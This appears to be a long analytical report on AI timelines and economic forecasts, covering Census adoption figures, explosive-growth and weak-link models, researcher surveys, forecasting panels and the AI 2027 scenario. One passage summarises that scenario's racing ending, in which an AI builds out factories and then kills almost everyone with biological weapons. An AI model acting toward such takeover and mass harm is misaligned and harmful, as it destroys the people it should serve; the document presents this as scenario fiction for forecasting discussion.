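*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, according to the latest Census Bureau figures. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Firms' forecasts suggested that the total would reach 28.2% in six months, although their previous forecast had been 2.3 percentage points too low.

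The longer series overstates the growth in firms' AI use. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that AI use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18% because the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services. The rise from 18% to 25% over the following year is a better guide to the current pace.

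If adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve through those last two figures, it will pass 50% in 2029 and 90% in about 2034. Going from 5% to 50% would take about seven years, compared with about twenty for electric motors. However, David's figures measure the share of factories' power that came from motors, while the Census counts any firm that uses AI at all. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In last winter's Census survey, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split about evenly between increases and cuts.

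So far, AI has affected US GDP mainly through the money companies spend on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centres. He found that they had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that accompanied them. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to American output.

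That estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees some signs of them but calls them "debatable and not large". Labour productivity rose about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but a measure that subtracts the effect of working existing people and equipment harder grew by only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement in productivity began for reasons that predate generative AI.

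GDP statistics may miss part of the AI boom. Epoch AI calculates that they omit most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, which makes GDP growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low. It thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which would be large enough to distort any test of these forecasts.

Furman's description of individual firms resembles David's account of factories. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports that Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot, while most have hardly started and some have become less productive because their staff spend time working out what to do with it. As the others catch up, he expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

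None of this is strong evidence against very rapid growth later, because the models that predict such growth assume AI that can replace people in most or all jobs, and no firm can buy that today.

### Labour that can be copied

"Explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Davidson argued in 2021 that sufficiently advanced AI could cause explosive growth, and gave it a 30% chance this century if such AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

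Their main argument starts with the fact that an economy can manufacture machines but not workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last because there are fewer people to run it. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can produce labour too. Doubling both machines and labour should roughly double output. Some of the new labour can also do research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. The additional output is then invested in more machines and AI workers.

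The condition for accelerating growth in their model is

*b* + *q* > 1

where *b* is the number of doublings of output from one doubling of all machines and AI workers, and *q* is the number of doublings of productivity from one doubling of research spending, once its full effect has come through. Erdil and Besiroglu take *q* to be 0.32 from past American data, so doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Growth then accelerates as long as *b* is above 0.68. If doubling every input doubles output, *b* is 1. It would be lower if land, energy or anything else in limited supply held production back.

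They also show that output could grow by more than 30% a year without new ideas, if computing power equivalent to one worker were cheap enough. They estimate that it would cost $15,000, assuming that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Growth would then exceed 30% if the economy invested about 20% of its output, as rich countries often have. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The argument therefore shares the main weakness of biological anchors, which is that it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. However, if hardware prices halved every two and a half years, they would fall enough to offset a tenfold higher estimate in about eight years.

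Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these ideas in one simulation. Investment buys computing power, which improves AI. Better AI automates more tasks and raises output, which funds more investment. The model also includes the cost of expanding too quickly. Simulated growth can reach 30% a year, but Epoch warns that the model's predictions are likely to be poor near and after full automation, when growth would be fastest.

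### The tasks that stay slow

Many economists reply that output depends on the tasks machines can't yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, used earlier to describe how easily extra code could replace other research work.

Suppose a firm makes furniture, and design and assembly are equally important. AI gives it ten times as much design work, but assembly stays the same. If the two can't replace each other at all (an elasticity of 0), output doesn't rise. With an elasticity of 0.5,

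output = 2 / (1/design + 1/assembly) = 2 / (1/10 + 1) ≈ 1.8

so output rises by about 80%, and even unlimited design would only double it. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to about 3.2 times its old level, and unlimited design would make it unlimited too.

Jones and Tonetti apply this to the whole economy. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work accounting for a third of GDP, while nothing else changes. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than 20%.

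That calculation keeps people in their current jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let the economy move its workers and other resources to the tasks that remain. If a fraction *f* of tasks stays slow and *σ* is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1/*f*)^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)) if nobody moves, and (1/*f*)^(1/(1−*σ*)) if everyone does.

| Tasks with unlimited automation | Elasticity | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
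|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| One third | 0.75 | 3.4× | 5.1× |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1,000× | 10,000× |

When AI automates 90% of tasks, the answer changes tenfold depending on whether workers can move to the remaining tasks. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the economy would start near the "nobody moves" column and approach the other over years of retraining. Unlimited automation is also an exaggeration, since AI workers need chips and power.

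Jones and Tonetti's simulations over time let people move between tasks. In one, growth is still slow because automation proceeds gradually, as it has since 1950. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this simulation, Jones expects the large gains to come late, because AI must first remove the vast majority of weak links (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

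The historical evidence behind these simulations is weaker than the formulas suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks in each industry had been automated, and when, a method they call heroic. From those estimates, they inferred that machines' productivity had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's across private business. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

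Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more basic objection. In the model, new ideas improve every automated task in the same way, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that specifically improves AI, and a stock of digital workers that investment can enlarge. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Its author expects at least 30% by then, because automation would happen earlier than Jones assumes.

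Other economists expect AI to add very little to productivity growth in the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimated 0.7. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's essentially hold AI's abilities fixed at their 2023 level. They cover a limited technology, so they don't conflict with a forecast of what would follow full automation.

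The dispute is also partly about what to measure. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If robots made goods almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever stayed scarce, such as care from another person. The number of factories could then double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. That world might well meet the definition of transformative AI but not the usual definition of explosive growth.

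### Whether offices could change before laboratories

In the milestones so far, AI automates its own research before it transforms the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They attribute the opposing view, that AI will matter mainly through research, to Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and others.

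*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* gives two reasons to expect wide economic change before the full automation of research, or along with it. The first is that research has historically contributed only a modest part of economic growth, including about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. The second is that a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning. Researchers have to carry out long projects, use many kinds of information and act on their own initiative. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, and automating those jobs would be worth far more.

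This argument makes claims about both value and order, but broad automation could produce most of AI's economic value even if AI research were automated first. The 20% figure also comes from a period when skilled researchers were scarce, and research might contribute much more if AI multiplied the number of researchers by thousands.

The evidence so far suggests that AI research will be automated before the wider economy, at least for partial automation. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only broad supervision, while about three-quarters of American firms do not use AI at all.

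Erdil and Barnett's case is stronger for the last part of research to be automated. Replacing the best human researchers may require judgement similar to a manager's or a lawyer's. In that case, the Automated Coder could arrive well before broad change, while the superhuman AI researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI could arrive close together. Offices could start to change at about the same time as laboratories finish automating research, and factories and building sites could follow later.

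If AI automates much of the economy before it can take over its own research, noticeable changes in wages, employment and AI companies' revenue should serve as warning signs. If AI research is automated first, the economic statistics could look ordinary until very late.

### What each view predicts next

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a normal technology | More firms use AI each year, but deep reorganisation takes decades, even after large advances in the laboratory. | Hospitals, courts and banks hand over whole jobs within a few years of AI being able to do them. |
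| Furman's forecast | US productivity growth rises to about 2.5% a year. | Growth stays near 1.5%, or goes far above 2.5% for several years. |
| Weak links, with automation at its historical pace | Growth rises by only about half a percentage point by 2075. | Growth clearly accelerates within the next decade. |
| Weak links, with the whole economy automating like the computer industry | Growth passes 6% by 2030. | Growth is still near 2% in the early 2030s. |
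| Broad automation first | AI replaces large amounts of ordinary office work before, or as, companies fully automate AI research. | A superhuman AI researcher arrives while most offices work much as they do now. |
| Industrial explosion | Once AI can do all cognitive work, robot output reaches tens of millions within a few years and electricity generation doubles in about four. | Such AI exists for several years, governments permit its use, and robot production barely grows. |

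The computer-industry scenario already looks too fast, because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the recent 2.5% for American labour productivity. The industrial explosion is much harder to test now, because it begins only when AI can do people's work. If that happens in 2030, Binder's figures imply twice as much electricity by about 2034 and four times as much by 2036. If AI instead takes forty years, as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the main gains would come in the early 2060s.

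## What surveys and forecasting panels say

Most of the detailed forecasts so far come from a few small groups whose members read one another's work and sometimes adopt one another's estimates. Surveys and panels collect the views of far more people, few of whom have built a forecasting model. Surveys and panels are a useful check on the detailed forecasts, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

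### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they polled 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Two of the questions concerned very similar milestones:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
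- **Full automation of labour:** for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Earlier surveys had found a similar gap, including *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which polled 352 researchers.

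| Survey year | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents could still have given later dates for occupations because they were thinking of when employers would actually replace people, which could take decades longer, but many of them would have had to follow the instruction for tasks and ignore it for occupations.

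Grace and colleagues also wondered whether the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house by 2040, and when they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume no major disruption to science, but this could explain a gap of seven decades only if they otherwise expected a very serious disruption.

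Some respondents were careless. In 196 cases they gave probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. However, carelessness should scatter the answers to both questions, rather than make the answers to one much later than the answers to the other in three successive surveys.

Question order seems a better explanation. Before the question about all labour, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. That probably brought to mind specific obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. This is a guess, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

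The respondents' dates conflict elsewhere too. They expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050, three years after they expected machines to do every task better than people. They seem to have answered each question separately, without a consistent picture of how AI would develop.

### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked for the same forecasts in two ways. They asked a random half of their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half for the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. Forecasts of that milestone reached a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years away, with the first question and in 2057, 34 years away, with the second.

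Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so both count equally in the headline date of 2047. The listed periods may influence people's answers, since 40 years can seem like a reasonable answer when the list runs that far.

Changes in the forecasts between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the questions stay the same. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the version of the 2023 question that produced later forecasts put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two versions combined in 2022.

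The statistical method also affects the results, especially for distant dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. For full automation of labour, the half of respondents given the fixed-year version were asked about periods of up to 50 years, but the headline date was 93 years away. Their contribution to that date therefore depends on extending their curves well beyond 50 years.

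Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50. A gamma curve through those two points, the type used in the survey, reaches 50% after 84 years, while a lognormal curve through the same points reaches it after 94. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

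The survey's median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans in the same period. Both figures were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released during that time.

### The spring 2026 panel

A panel that regularly answers new questions can show whether its members forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, which includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They proved their skill on geopolitical questions, so it may not carry over fully to AI.

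In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

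Both groups gave only an 80% chance that it would arrive this century, and those dates assume that it does, so their overall forecast is later than the dates suggest. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, which would put the overall median at around 2057.

The question also requires more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time it takes to persuade them. Relying on the panel's judgement led to a reporting error in an earlier LEAP survey, which asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later classify AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. As titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*,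 someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

On another question in the spring survey, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts can be consistent, because AI could transform the world without mastering every office job, and because the first figure is an average while the second comes from medians. 2050 is therefore not the panel's date for transformative AI.

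### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can make predictions and update them at any time. In the summer of 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In February, the median had been April 2033, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki.

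The median forecast for an easier question, when "weakly general" AI will arrive, has moved much more. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. By 2023 it was January 2026. That date passed without such a system, and by the summer of 2026 the median was September 2027. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, such as doing the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game. AI could become extremely capable before anyone bothers to combine these skills in one system.

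The Metaculus and LEAP expert forecasts differ by about two decades, partly because they answer different questions. The forecasters also differ. The discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes Metaculus as popular in communities where belief in early AGI is common.

Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks the forecasts of well-known individuals and finds that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have been responding to the same evidence, but if they were also copying one another, their agreement is weaker evidence.

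### Anthropic's staff and the public

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. They found that 91% of staff but 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They polled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

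Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, on average, and employed Americans expected 28% of theirs. This comparison is harder to interpret because the jobs are so different. A programmer and a nurse could agree about AI's future and still give very different answers. The question about discoveries is a better test of their views on AI.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI, rather than in their theories of the labour market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Staff at AI companies see AI help with coding every day. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and employees benefit if customers and investors expect it too. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effects of experience, selection and incentives.

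### Ninety-five old predictions

Researchers have long suspected that predictions of AI are unreliable. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that 34% of expert predictions put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little support for the idea that experts predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

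Their best-known result, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a column recording how people had reached their predictions as a record of who was an expert. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

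| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The difference between the two groups of researchers probably reflects selection, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. Public statements are selective too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that 63 researchers in an early survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie made less optimistic predictions than the six early public ones in the same collection. Surveys reduce this problem, but people still choose whether to respond, and only 15% of those contacted in 2023 did. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had greatly affected the results.

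Forecasters still favored dates about 20 years away after the correction. The 2023 survey's date for AI to be able to do every task was 24 years ahead, and so was the LEAP experts' date of 2050. The repeated 24-year gap may partly reflect habit, since AI improved quickly between the two forecasts. But it could also be a coincidence, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave much longer waits.

Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to doubt expert AGI forecasts that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts make good judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone forecasting AGI decades ahead may never find out. Short-term questions about benchmarks give forecasters that quick feedback.

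### What the panels got wrong

Most forecasters have so far underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached that score just after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. However, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

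Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months. The leaders' financial interest in optimism is a reason to check their claims, but they were not the least accurate group.

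The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had generated a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

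Forecasts about the economy were more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks. Most people expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Underestimating benchmark progress therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster's date for AGI is too late. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress no better than people with later dates. The groups disagreed mainly about how much benchmark progress would matter outside the tests.

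### A spring forecast after the autumn

The LEAP panel's near-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's average since 2019. But METR had already measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which would have put the horizon at nearly six hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the poll closed.

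Experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was for 50% success. If horizons at 80% success are still four to six times shorter, they had reached about 4.5 to 7 hours by November and should reach eight hours by early 2027.

The panel's AGI date deserves more weight than these forecasts because it depends on slower developments, such as AI mastering every kind of office work at a reasonable cost. But it needs revising, because the panellists answered before the Navier–Stokes result and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which helped convince Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Repeating the survey might not fully correct the date, since panels can be slow to change their views. In the nine months before the spring poll,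 experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

Someone who started from the panel's roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and judged the autumn's events three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, would raise their estimate to 43%. That is a large change, but the result is still far from the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who give a 35–65% chance that a harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, will be reached before 2028.

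## Year-by-year scenarios and how they have scored

The group behind those odds is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario. A forecast spreads probability over many possible outcomes, whereas a scenario follows one path through them, with dates, names and numbers. The group published its probabilities separately. Following one path in such detail makes *AI 2027* easy to remember and fairly easy to check, but also easy to believe for the wrong reasons.

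### Twelve likely steps

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if each step in it is likely. Suppose a scenario has twelve steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹² ≈ 7%

At 90% per step, it is still only 28%.

The most likely single path is also unusually smooth. In this example, it is the one where all twelve steps happen. But there are 66 ways for exactly two steps to fail, and if the steps are independent, their combined chance is 28%, four times the chance that all twelve happen. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared this to a picture in which each dot has a 51% chance of being black and is otherwise white. The most likely single picture is solid black, but almost every picture generated this way would be about half white.

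The 7% is the chance of the whole story happening, and the story's main claim can be much more likely. If automating AI research required only three of the twelve steps, its chance would be 0.8³, or about 51%, plus the chance of getting there by some other route. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese spies steal an American model, but American research would probably speed up without the theft.

### Why detail persuades

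People often find a story more believable when it has more detail, though each added detail can only make it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. At a 1982 conference, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations.

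The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they had not thought of or had not taken seriously.

Merely imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave better odds to the candidate it had imagined as the winner. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that 47% of householders who had imagined using cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits.

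The effect reverses when the outcome is hard to picture. In a 1985 study, Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

A vivid scenario could therefore correct readers' underestimate of an outcome or lead them to overestimate it. Someone who had never been able to picture an intelligence explosion may have given it too little weight before reading *AI 2027* and too much afterwards. The slow alternative, in which offices and hospitals reorganise over forty years, makes a less engaging story.

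### The case for writing one anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo defends scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he accepted that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims. But he finds that writing one out can change his mind about whether it is plausible. Sometimes he expects nonsense and finds that each step makes sense, and sometimes he finds plot holes that he can't fix.

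Writing a scenario also raises questions that nobody had asked. While writing an earlier one in 2021, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say when users asked whether they had feelings. He told Collier that he thought of the question only because the story had reached that point. The same scenario had AI assistants playing video games with their users. Kokotajlo later realised that processing the images would cost a great deal and bring in little revenue, which he could have worked out at the time with a rough calculation.

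Concrete scenarios can also help people who disagree. Two forecasters may argue about a "fast takeoff" without noticing that they mean different things by it, but they can't easily miss the difference if each has written down what happens in March 2027. A scenario can be the most likely path its author knows of even when its probability is tiny.

Companies and governments have long used scenarios differently. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell presented managers with several contrasting futures, including one with a sharp rise in oil prices. The price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Planners who work this way often choose two big uncertainties and combine them to get four futures. For AI, the uncertainties might be whether companies automate AI research soon or late, and whether the rest of the economy adopts AI quickly or slowly. These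 planners usually avoid assigning probabilities, because managers would then prepare only for the most likely future.

*AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same story until late 2027, by which time AI already does most of the research. Neither shows what a slow decade would look like. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which would have helped to fill this gap. But a set of four contrasting futures is hard to prove wrong, because one of them will usually look about right afterwards. A single dated story is much easier to prove wrong, which makes it more useful for judging the forecasters who wrote it.

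### How AI 2027 was written, and what happens in it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story twice, one period at a time. They first completed the ending in which the companies keep racing, and later added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

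The forecasters included some algorithmic breakthroughs in the scenario, even though no particular one had more than a 50% chance of happening in any given month. They thought that some breakthroughs would probably come before the superhuman coder, so they picked the ones that seemed likeliest. One of them explained in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* that choosing the likeliest event each time would have produced an odd story, since it might never have included a breakthrough.

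The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The right-hand column compares the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what it would be without AI's help, where Kokotajlo and colleagues give a figure.

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. | |
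| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. | |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for coding and releases it to the public. | 1.5× |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI research under its leading company, DeepCent. | |
| Late 2026 | A cheaper model throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. | |
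| January 2027 | Agent-2 can do research engineering almost as well as the best people. OpenBrain keeps it private. | 3× |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2. | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. | 4× |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful. | 10× |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3. | |

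In the scenario, superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. *When Decades Become Days* recounts the racing ending, in which an AI spends some months covering the land with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the two halves of their story rest on different evidence. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought that year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

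### The scenario of 2021

Part of *AI 2027*'s reputation comes from an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on writing imagined futures in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He had intended to go on to AGI and beyond, but later said he "chickened out".

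In "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would write notes to itself before answering, that companies would get better results by letting models run longer, that the United States would limit chip exports to China, and that training runs would cost more than $100 million. All of these happened. He also predicted that revenue would cover the cost of training in 2023 and that AI assistants would finally work well in 2026.

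Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The export limits came in 2022 instead of the predicted 2024, and AI reached human level at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The predicted flood of AI propaganda did not arrive. Alexander was promoting a scenario he had helped write, so a more independent assessment is useful.

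*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Altogether, 19 claims were right, 9 were partly right or unclear, and 7 were wrong. The share of correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. One person graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but a decline is to be expected as a story gets further from its starting point.

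Kokotajlo was better at predicting what the technology would do than how people would respond to it. He wrongly expected political groups to retreat into separate internets with their own AI, and new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He also expected developers to train agents on games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. The grader thought that where Kokotajlo was wrong about AI's abilities, he had usually been too cautious.

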